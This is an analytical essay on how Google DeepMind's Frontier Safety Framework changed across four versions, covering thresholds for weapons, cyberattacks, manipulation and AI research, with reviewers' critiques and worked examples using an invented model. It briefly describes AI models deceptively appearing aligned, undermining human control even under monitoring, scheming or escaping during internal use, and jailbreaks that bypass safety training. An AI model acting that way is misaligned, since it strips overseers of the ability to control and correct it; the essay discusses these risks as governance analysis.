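# Whether Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework grew stronger or weaker as it was revised

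## What the framework is and how it has been revised

The Frontier Safety Framework is a public document in which Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory behind Google's Gemini models, explains how it checks its most capable models for severe dangers and what it does when it finds one. Google published the first version on 17 May 2024 and has revised it three times, most recently on 17 April 2026. The framework covers dangers such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, help an attacker disrupt a country's infrastructure, or speed up AI research so much that society could no longer manage the risks. Google handles lesser problems under its general AI Principles and other safety rules.

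The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (2026), applies to frontier models, meaning those whose reasoning and ability to act on their own come near or exceed those of Google's other models. It mostly doesn't cover small, cheap models, although Google may check one whose abilities seem to have jumped.

### Why a company writes one

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of developers promised to publish such policies. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Google was the third frontier company to do so, according to a newsletter review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic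 calls its counterpart the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

These early policies were voluntary. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which announced the first version, gave Google's reason for adopting one: progress might bring dangers that existing models did not pose. There is also a practical reason to write the rules early. Once a model exists, the company has already spent the money and probably has a launch date, so it is a bad time to start arguing about how much danger is too much. A framework settles part of that argument in advance by specifying what Google will do before going ahead with a model that has a certain capability.

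The framework also benefits the company. One stated purpose of version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is to "enable AI innovation and deployment", and setting danger thresholds in effect permits everything below them. Version 3.1 explicitly treats a model that reaches none of the thresholds as acceptable for further development and release, as far as severe risks are concerned.

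The framework is no longer entirely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define tiers of risk. But in the passages METR quotes, both let developers decide where to set the risk thresholds, so Google still writes its own rules and can revise them.

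### The steps, with an invented model

The four versions share the same basic steps, though Google has reworded most of them. The example below illustrates these steps with an invented model, Heron, and assumes that Google is worried about one danger, cyberattacks. Heron's test scores are also invented, since Google puts no pass marks in the framework.

Before Heron exists, Google's researchers trace the routes by which a model could lead to severe harm and work out the minimum capabilities a model would need for each route. Google calls that minimum a critical capability level. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind currently sets the level at enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The level describes the model without safeguards, so Google can still release a model that reaches it if the safeguards are good enough.

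Version 3.1 adds a lower tier, the tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but not severe. The glossary defines neither "significant" nor "severe", so the line between them is a matter of judgement.

An early warning evaluation then measures how close a model is to a critical capability level. Heron, for example, might face twenty simulated break-ins, from easy to very hard. The testers would also give it software tools and extra computing time, because people who build on the model or attack with it will do the same. Without these, the test would make Heron look weaker than it is.

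Suppose Google's experts reckon that a model at the critical level would manage sixteen of the twenty. Waiting for a score of sixteen would be a mistake, since Google tests at intervals and the next Heron could jump from twelve to seventeen in between. Google therefore sets an alert threshold lower down, at ten, and the gap between ten and sixteen is its safety buffer. Heron scores eleven. This result signals that a Heron model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. It does not show that Heron has already reached it. (In version 1.0 Google spoke of a model "passing" the early warning evaluations, but the idea was the same.)

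Google now draws up a response plan. Specialists, including some from outside if Google sees the need, assess how close Heron is to the critical level and what could go wrong. The plan is usually to put safeguards in place. Version 3.1 also lets Google move the alert threshold instead, if it judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, so Heron's threshold might rise from ten to thirteen. That is sensible if the break-ins turned out to be too easy. But it also lets Google change a threshold that is meant to warn Google itself, and outsiders would need to see its reasons to judge whether the change was justified or just convenient.

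The safeguards come in two kinds. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft or tampering. They matter because a thief who has the weights can remove Google's safety training. Google specifies how much protection a model needs using a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. The scale ranks security by the attackers a developer can withstand. For a model at the cyber level, Google DeepMind now recommends "Security Level 2+", a level it added to the scale. This level combines RAND's second level with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

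Deployment mitigations cover people who use Heron through Google's products. Google can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor users' requests and Heron's answers, close accounts, verify users' identities, and patch jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training.

The last step is approval. Google estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If further tests show that Heron has reached the critical level, its team must also write a safety case, a documented argument, open to review, that the safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. The team might argue, for instance, that hired attackers rarely got past the refusals and that monitoring caught them when they did. Under version 3.1, Heron can then be released to the public only if the "appropriate governance function" inside Google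 approves. In version 1.0, Google named no such step and said only that it would not deploy models with critical capabilities without appropriate safeguards.

Those who decide can also consider how widely Google plans to release Heron, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other companies already offer. Google DeepMind reasons that Heron adds little danger if a rival sells a model that is just as good at break-ins and has weaker safeguards. A conditional clause is a passage that makes a safeguard depend on something else in this way, such as the conduct of other developers.

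### Four versions in 23 months

The text has grown from 7 pages to 20.

- Version 1.0, 17 May 2024 (7 pages). It covers four areas: autonomy (models that can acquire resources and keep themselves running), biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Google called it "exploratory" and laid out fixed ladders of safeguards, five rungs for security and four for deployment.
- Version 2.0, 4 February 2025. The scope now takes in deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' aims while it pursues others. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes a text about that danger and about misuse.
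- Version 3.0, 22 September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced wider risk domains and a more refined risk assessment. The new domain was harmful manipulation, which means using a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.
- Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 (20 pages). It introduces tracked capability levels, merges misalignment (models that act against their developers' intentions) with machine learning research, and raises the recommended security for three kinds of misuse.

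Google's change log for version 3.1 lists six changes. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) calls three of them editorial: more detail on the process, a description of internal governance, and the glossary. The update also added a new class of threshold, which is harder to call minor despite the version number.

Version 3.1 appears to be the latest. Google DeepMind's frontier safety page lists it as the newest version, and Rijo reported the same on 23 September 2026. Google DeepMind's safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), came out in October and assesses critical and tracked levels separately, which are the terms used in 3.1.

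### What "stronger" can mean

METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve published policies, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. Google's version 3.0 had all nine, as did the policies of five other companies. But counting elements can't show whether a framework has improved, because a weak halting clause counts the same as a strict one.

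The simplest meaning of "stronger" is wider coverage. A framework widens when it covers another danger, as Google's did with manipulation, or another situation, such as Google's own staff using a model. Coverage can also narrow. Autonomy was one of the four areas in 2024 but is not a separate area in version 3.1.

Lower thresholds make the rules apply sooner without changing the list of dangers. If Google lowered Heron's alert threshold from ten break-ins to eight, it would have to draw up a response plan sooner. The tracked levels in 3.1 have a similar effect because they cover models that could do significant harm but fall short of the critical level.

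What Google commits to do once a model crosses a threshold depends largely on the framework's verbs. "Will" is more binding than "aim to", which is more binding than "may" or "recommend". A revision could lower Heron's threshold to eight and, in the same paragraph, change "will formulate a response plan" to "may formulate a response plan". Heron would then reach the threshold earlier, but Google would be free to do nothing about it.

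Precision matters because people outside Google need to be able to tell whether the company kept its word. In 2024 Google illustrated one of its research thresholds with a tripling in the pace of algorithmic progress. The nearest equivalent in version 3.1 refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which gives no figure to check. An exact number can still be wrong, though, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The blogger Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, sees all the large laboratories moving towards overall judgements of this sort. He thinks they work where the safety culture is strong and fail completely where those in charge only want to look careful.

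The remaining question is whether anyone outside Google examines the tests, the safeguards or the decision. The newsletter review of 3.1 judged the update an improvement overall, mainly for the tracked levels and the tighter security, but found the new governance section thin and outside accountability limited. That seems right based on the text. The governance section is a single paragraph that names no committee or officer, and external experts take part "as needed". Google's practice goes further than the text, since the contents of the Google DeepMind report on Gemini 4 Argon include independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But Google could stop this testing without breaking a promise in the framework. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the industry's testing still happens inside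 the companies that build the models.

One revision can strengthen one of these and weaken another, so each needs its own score. The policy on telling outsiders about a dangerous model is an example. In version 1.0 (2024), Google DeepMind was only "exploring internal policies" for alerting relevant bodies, but the alerts it had in mind could come as soon as a model reached the evaluation thresholds. In version 3.1 (2026), the wording is firmer, since Google "aims" to inform government authorities, but only when a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to overall public safety. Heron, with its eleven break-ins, would have come under the 2024 idea, but under the 2026 text Google would have no stated intention of telling anyone about it.

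## Three views of the revisions

Reviewers have reached three verdicts on how Google revised the framework. Some think Google strengthened it, above all in version 2.0. Others think Google dropped some of its firmest wording. The most critical view is that Google promised so little in version 1.0 that there was hardly anything to weaken. These views can overlap, and at least one reviewer has held parts of all three.

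### Google strengthened it

Rohin Shah and Seb Farquhar are on the Google DeepMind team working on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, they write that "we substantially strengthened the Frontier Safety Framework" and single out version 2.0 (Shah and Farquhar, 2026).

Their main reason is that version 2.0 made much clearer which safeguards Google expects at each level of danger. Version 1.0 listed levels of danger and levels of protection but didn't link them. If Heron had reached the cyber level in 2024, Google's staff could not have looked up how well to guard its weights. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, called adding these links "high on our list of priorities", and Google added them within months.

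Shah and Farquhar also say that Google was the first company to put a section on misalignment in such a framework. Misalignment overlaps with autonomy and automated AI research, but they treat it as a separate danger. A model might, for example, be able to do AI research unaided without having any hidden aims. Accounts differ on how far Google had got with misalignment by version 3.0. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported Google's claim that it had moved beyond exploratory measures, whereas the newsletter review of version 3.1 describes misalignment as an exploratory area in all the earlier versions.

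Third, Shah and Farquhar believe the framework kept Google alert to severe risks and got teams to start on safeguards well before they needed them. Their example is probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Adding probes to a live product means changing many parts of Google's computer systems, so teams needed to start early. They also say the work has spread from their own team to a huge number of teams across Google. They are well placed to know this, but they helped build the system they are praising, and outsiders can't easily check whether Google would have built the probes without the framework.

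Version 3.1 has a more independent supporter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written in a personal capacity by a staff member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, calls the update "a meaningful improvement". Besides the tracked levels and the tighter security, it welcomes the fact that Google appears to have kept a single framework, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document to meet their legal duties in California and the European Union. With one document, a reader doesn't have to work out which of two texts governs a decision.

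The same reviewer criticizes Google for not saying in the governance section who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google also does not say when it will bring in outside experts or what it will show them, although Anthropic has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The reviewer thinks one of the new tracked levels, which covers a model's ability to act by stealth and understand its own situation, is arguably the most important to get right, but finds Google's definition "notably vague". The reviewer's praise is therefore for a better internal process, which is less reassuring to a reader who distrusts Google's judgement.

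Outside rankings don't settle much about whether the framework grew stronger or weaker, because they compare companies with one another. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, again placed Google DeepMind in the top three alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic led five of the six areas and OpenAI led the other. Google could hold its place while all three companies' frameworks got better or all got worse.

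### Google loosened parts of it

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed version 2.0 in February 2025, the month Google published it. His review only partly supports the view that Google loosened the framework, because he called the update "good news" and "definitely a step forward". He credited Google with more detail, the new material on deceptive alignment, and a short governance section that named an internal council to review how Google carries out the framework. But he also listed ways in which the update was a step backwards.

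One concerned the testing schedule. In version 1.0 Google set numerical targets for how often it would test its models, and in version 2.0 it replaced them with a more flexible rule. Mowshowitz had already thought the old gaps between tests were too long. He accepted that a rigid rule will sometimes be foolish, but he still wanted "hard commitments in such places at current trust levels". His reasoning is clearest in his comments on Meta's framework in the same review, where he stressed the value of settling precautions in advance. Even a poorly chosen number helps with this, because a manager who wants to skip a test has to admit to missing a stated interval, whereas under a flexible rule the manager can argue that the test wasn't due.

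His second complaint was about deployment safeguards. Google replaced the levels of safeguards in version 1.0 with a general procedure of applying safeguards and then writing a safety case. At one of the old levels, Google would prevent all access to the dangerous capability. As Mowshowitz understood Google's thinking, the new procedure would still lead it to do so whenever weaker safeguards were inadequate. He accepted the logic but wanted the level kept, since "you can almost never be too explicit in situations like this". He also objected that Google still said little about the safeguards except that they should be adequate, which left it "wide latitude, as long as it makes its safety case".

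He also noticed that autonomy was no longer on the list of dangers and that persuasion was still missing. Google dealt with much of the complaint about persuasion when it added harmful manipulation in version 3.0.

Another commenter on the same review attacked a different part of version 2.0, the passage where Google says that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The commenter was almost certainly Tyler Johnston, executive director of The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The commenter also announced a report card on the policies that companies had promised at the Seoul summit. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* covered the grades, the highest of which was a B- for Anthropic.

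The commenter asked sarcastically whether the Seoul pledges had included a line allowing companies to "abandon these promises if others are doing worse". The commenter saw some value in stating intentions publicly, because lawmakers might later turn them into rules, but wrote that this "does not a commitment make". Part of the complaint was that if Google's safeguards were only things it expected to do, it should have called them that.

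Mowshowitz read the same passage and liked it. He compared the situation to a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory in which hunters who work together can catch a stag, but if one of them runs off after a hare, the others catch nothing. Similarly, strict security at Google achieves less if thieves can take an equally dangerous model from a rival, so Google is right to say that everyone needs strict security.

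Both readings seem correct to careful readers of the passage, because it both describes a problem and sets a term of Google's own policy. The description is sound, but the term gives Google a way out that would be open just when competition was fiercest. Google could have made the argument about collective action without making its own conduct conditional on it.

### There was little to weaken

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, published his review of version 1.0, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, on 18 May 2024, one day after Google released the framework. He observed that Google often used the word "aim" but never "commit" (Stein-Perlman, 2024). In *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a note he seems to have written earlier, he wondered whether the text should be called a responsible scaling policy.

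Stein-Perlman's deeper objection was that Google had not written anything precise enough to commit to. Google could have promised to test its models regularly, but not to apply the right safeguards after a bad result, because it had not said what those safeguards were. It left the contents of the response plan to be decided after a model had crossed an alert threshold. Stein-Perlman thought the testing plans were reasonable and the categories of danger well chosen. He guessed that Google had rushed the document out before the Seoul summit, and he had heard that the safety team had better plans. He hoped those plans only needed polishing and that nobody was weakening them to win approval from the company's leaders.

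Mowshowitz agreed with this assessment in June 2024, but added that even a highly incomplete framework is far better than none. He could therefore welcome version 2.0 the following February while listing what it had lost.

A DeepMind staff member answered Stein-Perlman point by point in the comments, and said that some of the faults were poor wording. For instance, the promise to test every three months was meant to continue after a model's release. Stein-Perlman had been dismayed to see Google put its existing security at level 0 on its own scale. The staff member replied that the document undersold Google, which already ran an insider threat programme and advanced simulated attacks, both of which RAND lists at its third level. Google had left out some commitments, the staff member said, because it preferred to try the framework for a while and fix any problems first, but it was running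 the tests anyway.

The most substantial exchange was about the word "deployment". Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether it covered Google's use of a model inside the company. Two weeks earlier, he had sent a senior DeepMind employee advice on writing these policies, and his first suggestion was to clarify this point. A staff member, whom Stein-Perlman identified as "Rohin" (presumably Rohin Shah), answered that the word normally meant external release, but pointed out that one of the safeguard levels did mention internal use. Stein-Perlman replied that this level seemed to be about employees misusing a model, and that he worried more about a model scheming or escaping while the company used it to develop AI. The staff member conceded that the safeguards were aimed only at misuse, because Google expected risks from misuse to appear first.

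If this view is right, Google withdrew an aim, not a promise, when it removed its testing interval in version 2.0. A first attempt at linking dangers to safeguards would also count as a large gain over having none. But removing the interval was still some loss, because an aim with a number in it lets outsiders ask why the company missed it.

Some critics think the later versions have the same basic defect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examined version 2.0 together with the frameworks of four other companies. Its paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argues that the companies have not outlined an adequate strategy for catastrophic risk and that the mechanisms they do describe leave dangerous gaps. It compares the frameworks with mature fields of risk assessment, where the worst possible accident falls far short of human extinction and the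 thing under assessment can't deliberately subvert the test. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), published three months after version 3.0, similarly measures developers against 65 weighted criteria, with practices adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A revision can improve on the previous version and still fall far short of standards like these.

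### Early science and revisable rules

Google generally answers these complaints by saying that nobody yet knows enough to settle the rules. Shah and colleagues accept that version 1.0 contained no commitments, explaining that "the science is in early stages" and that best practices will need to change. They care most about "whether the work is actually done", and they point to the tests that Google ran and published for Gemini 1.5, which they consider sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

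A change in how models become more capable illustrates this defence. Early proposals for AI rules, such as California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047, identified dangerous models by the size of their initial training. Developers then made models more capable by letting them do more computation while answering. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's R1, a powerful Chinese model of this kind, would have fallen below the bill's threshold. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, told Semafor that evaluations and safeguards had to evolve because of this shift and the arrival of AI agents. The reporter agreed, and thought that almost any law passed then would soon be out of date.

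The same problem could have affected Google's own testing schedule, which it had tied partly to growth in training compute. If a model can become much more capable without much more training, a test triggered by additional training may come too late. This is a decent reason to replace the old rule, but it gives less support for a new rule with no number, since Google could have kept the old interval as a minimum and added other triggers.

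The sharpest reply came from aysja, a user of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Shah and colleagues had suggested that better practices would grow out of version 1.0, but aysja argued that if a dangerous test result leads only to some unspecified plan, the framework is "a baseline of zero" and gives them nothing to grow from. If it was too early to make commitments in 2024, aysja asked, when would it stop being too early, and what would Google need to learn first? Without an answer, the companies seemed to be asking for "a blank check". In aysja's view, if the science is so young that nobody knows how to make these systems safe, and the results could be catastrophic, that is a stronger reason not to build AGI than to build it without commitments.

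DeepMind staff do not seem to have answered this, although they replied to other people's comments under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* about the size of their team and their research methods. The question has become harder to avoid since July 2026, when Shah and Farquhar described their field as "fully in the midgame", with more of their effort going into Google's products. They were describing their research as a whole, and a science at that stage can still have a lot to learn. But if the early stage justified a framework without commitments, Google should make some once that stage ends, and it has not said which. On its *Frontier Safety* page, Google DeepMind says only that it will continue to develop the framework as it identifies new risks.

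Judging a company by whether the work gets done also has a weakness, because outsiders may not be able to check. aysja describes criticising Anthropic several times and being told that the criticism would seem less serious to someone who knew what was happening inside the company, which nobody could reveal. The reassurance might be true, but outsiders cannot rely on it. Google's published test results are better because people can read them, but they cover only one model and don't show what Google will do with the next.

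Others fear that early commitments would lock in pointless bureaucracy instead of good plans, and aysja grants that this could happen. Writing about Meta, Mowshowitz said that a company that wants to tie its own hands should have a set procedure for changing its framework, at least when the change makes it more permissive. The rules would stay open to revision without becoming worthless, because the company could tighten one quickly after a new discovery but would have to explain itself before relaxing one. Stein-Perlman had noted that Google's first version did not say how the company would amend it. Such a procedure would answer most of the early-science defence, since it would leave Google free to learn, and Google does not obviously need to be able to relax its rules without giving reasons.

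### Where the views part

The dispute over thresholds is partly about what a threshold should be measured against. Stein-Perlman thought six of the seven levels in version 1.0 described capabilities that would be a very big deal, but he wouldn't call them too high without knowing which safeguards came with them. Mowshowitz worried that some of the levels in version 2.0 were higher still, though he preferred the new threshold for AI research to the old one. Version 2.0 referred to large reductions in the cost of an attack, and he asked what the cost was being compared with. If it was the cost using the best model already on the market, each new model could make attacks a little cheaper than the last without any of them reaching the threshold. Google has since answered this for cyberattacks in version 3.1, which uses a world without generative AI as the comparison.

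The GovAI reviewer finds the testing process in version 3.1 easier to follow, including a new check on whether an updated model has gained meaningful abilities. This check would probably trouble someone who wanted a fixed interval between tests, because Google decides what counts as meaningful.

The reviewers disagree less about safeguards than their tone suggests. The GovAI reviewer welcomes Security Level 2+ because it is stricter than the Level 2 that Google used to recommend for misuse. Mowshowitz wanted at least RAND's Level 3 for a model with any critical capability. Both positions are consistent with Google having raised its standard, but not to the level Mowshowitz wanted.

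The three views differ most on how much it matters whether the framework binds Google. Google's authors think a framework without commitments can still work if it gets people inside the company to run the tests and build the safeguards. Stein-Perlman gives little credit for plans that Google is free to drop, and the commenter on version 2.0 objects to treating such plans as fulfilling a pledge. The question matters more now than in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that lawmakers have begun to refer to these frameworks, so vague wording in a company's policy could lead to vague legal duties.

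Google's authors invite readers to judge them by their practice, so failures in practice must count against them. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing the company of violating its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their accusation depends on what Google tested and when it published the results, so reading the framework cannot confirm or refute it.

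Candour is harder to judge. MIRI accuses the companies of communicating in ways that hide the hard problems. Mowshowitz found a counterexample in version 2.0, where Google admitted that it did not yet know how to handle a model with advanced abilities to scheme against its developers. He thought this was acceptable as long as Google would stop if it had such a model before it had a solution. Critics can unintentionally discourage this kind of honesty. In the thread under Stein-Perlman's review, one commenter objected that he had criticised OpenAI for setting poor thresholds at the highest levels of danger but called Anthropic's policy promising, even though Anthropic had left its highest levels blank. He replied that Anthropic at least knew about the gap and acknowledged it. He advised companies to make firm commitments and to describe what else they expect to do in a clearly separate place.

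## Which capabilities count as critical

Each version of the framework contains seven thresholds, but only four of the original seven have a counterpart in version 3.1, and Google has reworded all four. It dropped the other three, added four new ones, and later dropped one of those.

The table gives every threshold in shortened form. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All the entries are critical capability levels except the two marked "tracked".

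| Danger | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acquires resources by itself and runs copies of itself on rented hardware | None | None | None |
| Weapons: less capable attackers | Helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat | Helps a low-resourced actor towards a mass casualty event (all CBRN) | Helps low to medium resourced actors enough to add expected harm at severe scale | As in 3.0 |
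| Weapons: experts | Helps an expert develop a novel biological threat | None | None | None |
| Weapons: lesser harm | None | None | None | Tracked: help that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
| Cyber: weak targets | Fully automates opportunistic attacks | Drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks | None | None |
| Cyber: severe attacks | Enables an amateur to carry them out | Cuts their cost tenfold or more | Adds expected harm at severe scale | As in 3.0 |
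| Harmful manipulation | None | None | Changes beliefs and behaviour enough to add expected harm at severe scale (exploratory) | As in 3.0 |
| AI research: acceleration | Could speed it up greatly, e.g. 3X algorithmic progress | Can speed up AI progress, or has done so, e.g. to 2x the 2020–2024 rate | Has sped up AI progress substantially from historical rates | As in 3.0 |
| AI research: automation | Automates the whole process at a fraction of labour costs | Automates the whole process at a competitive cost | Automates the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at similar cost | As in 3.0 |
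| Stealth: basic oversight | None | Could undermine human control if there are no extra safeguards (exploratory) | As in 2.0, but illustrative only | Tracked: nearly the same wording |
| Stealth: monitoring | None | Could undermine human control even when monitored (exploratory) | As in 2.0, but illustrative only | None |

Most of the capability descriptions that Google kept changed in the same way. In 2024 they covered things a model could do, such as help an amateur make a known biological weapon. By late 2025 they mostly covered what would result from people using the model, such as more expected harm or faster AI progress.

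### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* set two levels for help with biological threats. A model reached the amateur level if it significantly helped a non-expert develop a known threat, and the expert level if it helped someone with a PhD or more develop a new threat that could cause a high-severity incident. Google worried that a chatbot could teach amateurs how to obtain or use many dangerous agents that are otherwise out of their reach. Experts need less of that help, but very few agents can do exceptional damage. Google worried that an expert could enhance one of those agents or find another as harmful, which would make a very severe attack or accident more likely.

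Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced both biosecurity levels with a single level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached this level if it significantly helped a "low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses, making the actor substantially more able to cause a mass casualty event. Google had already been testing for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks in 2024 without including them in the framework. The change also removed the expert level. Google gave no reason for that in the document, although it explained in a footnote why it had removed autonomy.

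The 2.0 level might still have covered some experts, since a trained biologist working alone in a rented laboratory has few resources. But its wording fit them badly because it measured help with protocols, which an expert can often do without, while the expert in version 1.0 wanted help with a discovery.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) widened the range to "low to medium resourced actors" and dropped the mention of protocols. A model now reaches the level if its uplift, the extra ability it gives someone, adds expected harm at severe scale in certain "reference scenarios". A small team of experts might well be medium resourced, so the wider range probably brings some of them back. It is hard to say how many, because Google defines neither "low" nor "medium". The closest it comes is a remark that these actors are unlikely to threaten the security of model weights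 as much as OC3 groups, the middle of RAND's five categories of attacker. That seems to exclude states and well-funded weapons programmes.

Whether the CBRN level covers novel agents depends on the reference scenarios, the attacks Google imagines when it estimates harm. Google doesn't list them in the framework. If one of them involves a new pathogen, the CBRN level still covers part of what the old expert level covered. Otherwise, Google no longer has a threshold for an expert who uses AI to invent a pathogen.

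Leaving experts out would matter, because trained people may benefit from these models first. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says outside testers found that the model might save time for technically trained users but had minimal and sometimes negative value for less trained ones. There is still a case for leaving experts out. They are few, they can do harm without AI, and they would want help much like the help vaccine researchers want, so a threshold for them might hinder a lot of good work and stop few attacks. But Google doesn't make this case in the framework, and in 2024 it considered an expert's discoveries dangerous enough to need their own level.

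Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the wording of the critical level and adds a tracked level beneath it. Both levels cover the same low- to medium-resourced actors, so the tracked level extends coverage to less harmful attacks but not to more capable attackers.

### Cyberattacks

Google started with two cyber levels as well. A model reached the autonomy level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security. It reached the enablement level if it could help an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure.

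In version 2.0 Google made the autonomy level easier to reach. Full automation became just one example of how a model might "drastically reduce the cost" of a complete attack on a weak target, so a model that left a few steps to a person could count. The level for severe attacks changed more. Version 1.0 had covered only attacks by amateurs, but version 2.0 covered any attacker if the model cut the overall cost of the attack by "an order of magnitude or more", which means to a tenth or less. Help to an experienced criminal gang could therefore count.

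In a footnote to version 2.0, Google had answered Mowshowitz's question about the baseline by comparing the cost with that of an attack using AI tools from 2024. Because this baseline is fixed, small cost reductions from successive models would eventually add up to a tenfold cut.

In version 3.0, Google merged the two levels into one, which it still uses. This level depends on how much expected harm a model adds through "high impact" attacks. Google dropped the tenfold figure and the separate level for attacks on weak targets.

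Because of that second loss, a dangerous capability might no longer count as critical. Suppose a model allowed one criminal to extort money from ten thousand dental practices in a weekend. Each practice would lose little, but the total could be enormous. If the model did all the work itself, it would have reached the autonomy level in 2024. Now it counts only if the attacks are "high-impact", a term Google no longer defines. A footnote in version 2.0 gave as examples attacks on organisations with strong security and attacks with large-scale effects on critical infrastructure, and extorting dental practices fits neither. Google may now read the term more broadly. When it modelled cyber risk for Gemini 3 Pro, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, including worms, which spread from one computer to the next without human help.

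Google pointed out in both early versions that people with limited expertise can already attack weak targets, which is a reason to care less about those targets. Still, mass attacks on small organisations look like an obvious candidate for a tracked level, and version 3.1 has no tracked level for cyberattacks.

### A fivefold cut in the cost of an attack

Suppose that blacking out a city would cost an attacker $2 million without generative AI, $1 million with the AI tools of 2024, and $200,000 with Heron, the invented model from earlier. Heron would then make the attack five times cheaper than it was with the 2024 tools.

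Under version 1.0, the level depends on whether an amateur could carry out the attack, not on its price. Heron is below the level if the remaining $200,000 pays for skilled hackers, but has probably reached it if the money only pays for servers.

Under version 2.0, Heron is below the level because it cuts the cost to a fifth of what it was with 2024 tools, and the level requires a cut to a tenth. Google now uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, and compared with that, Heron's cut would be exactly tenfold.

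Versions 3.0 and 3.1 define the cyber level identically, and under either of them nobody could judge Heron from the prices alone. Google would also need to estimate how many groups would mount the attack, how likely each is to succeed and how much damage a blackout does. Say that 5 groups could afford it at $2 million and 40 could at $200,000, that each of them has a 1% chance of pulling it off in a given year, and that a blackout costs $10 billion. Expected harm is the number of groups times the chance times the damage:

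- Without generative AI: 5 × 0.01 × $10 billion = $0.5 billion a year.
- With Heron: 40 × 0.01 × $10 billion = $4 billion a year.

Heron therefore adds $3.5 billion a year in expected harm. Google gives no figure for "severe scale", so whether Heron counts as critical depends on the threshold Google uses. Heron has reached the critical level if severe harm starts at $1 billion a year, but not if it starts at $10 billion. In the second case, no tracked level would apply to Heron either, and Google would treat its cyberattack risk as acceptable for release.

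The newer wording is closer to what people care about. If the attack took down a shopping website instead and did $10 million of damage, with the other numbers unchanged, Heron would add only $3.5 million a year, a thousandth as much. A test based on price alone gives the same result for both attacks as long as both count as high impact. It also doesn't account for how many people want to attack. A model that made an attack twelve times cheaper would have reached the level in version 2.0 even if only one government would ever consider launching that attack.

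But the newer wording is also much harder to check. Under version 2.0, an outsider would have needed only two prices, one to divide by the other. The prices would have been rough, since Google's cyber modelling relied on one or two experts per past attack to estimate the cost of each stage, but a critic would have known which number to dispute and what result was too high. Under version 3.0, the critic has to estimate the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage, and then guess Google's cut-off as well. If each of the three estimates could be off by a factor of two, their product could be off by a factor of eight, which is as large as the difference between the world with Heron and the world without it.

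Google accepts part of this. In the same document on Gemini 3 Pro, it calls its estimates of harm from CBRN attacks "highly uncertain" because data is scarce, and uses them to rank scenarios and roughly gauge their scale. For cyberattacks, its testers still try to estimate how much the model would reduce attackers' average costs, the measure used in version 2.0, but Google no longer publishes how large a reduction would be too much. It could have adopted the new definition and kept the tenfold cut as a published warning sign.

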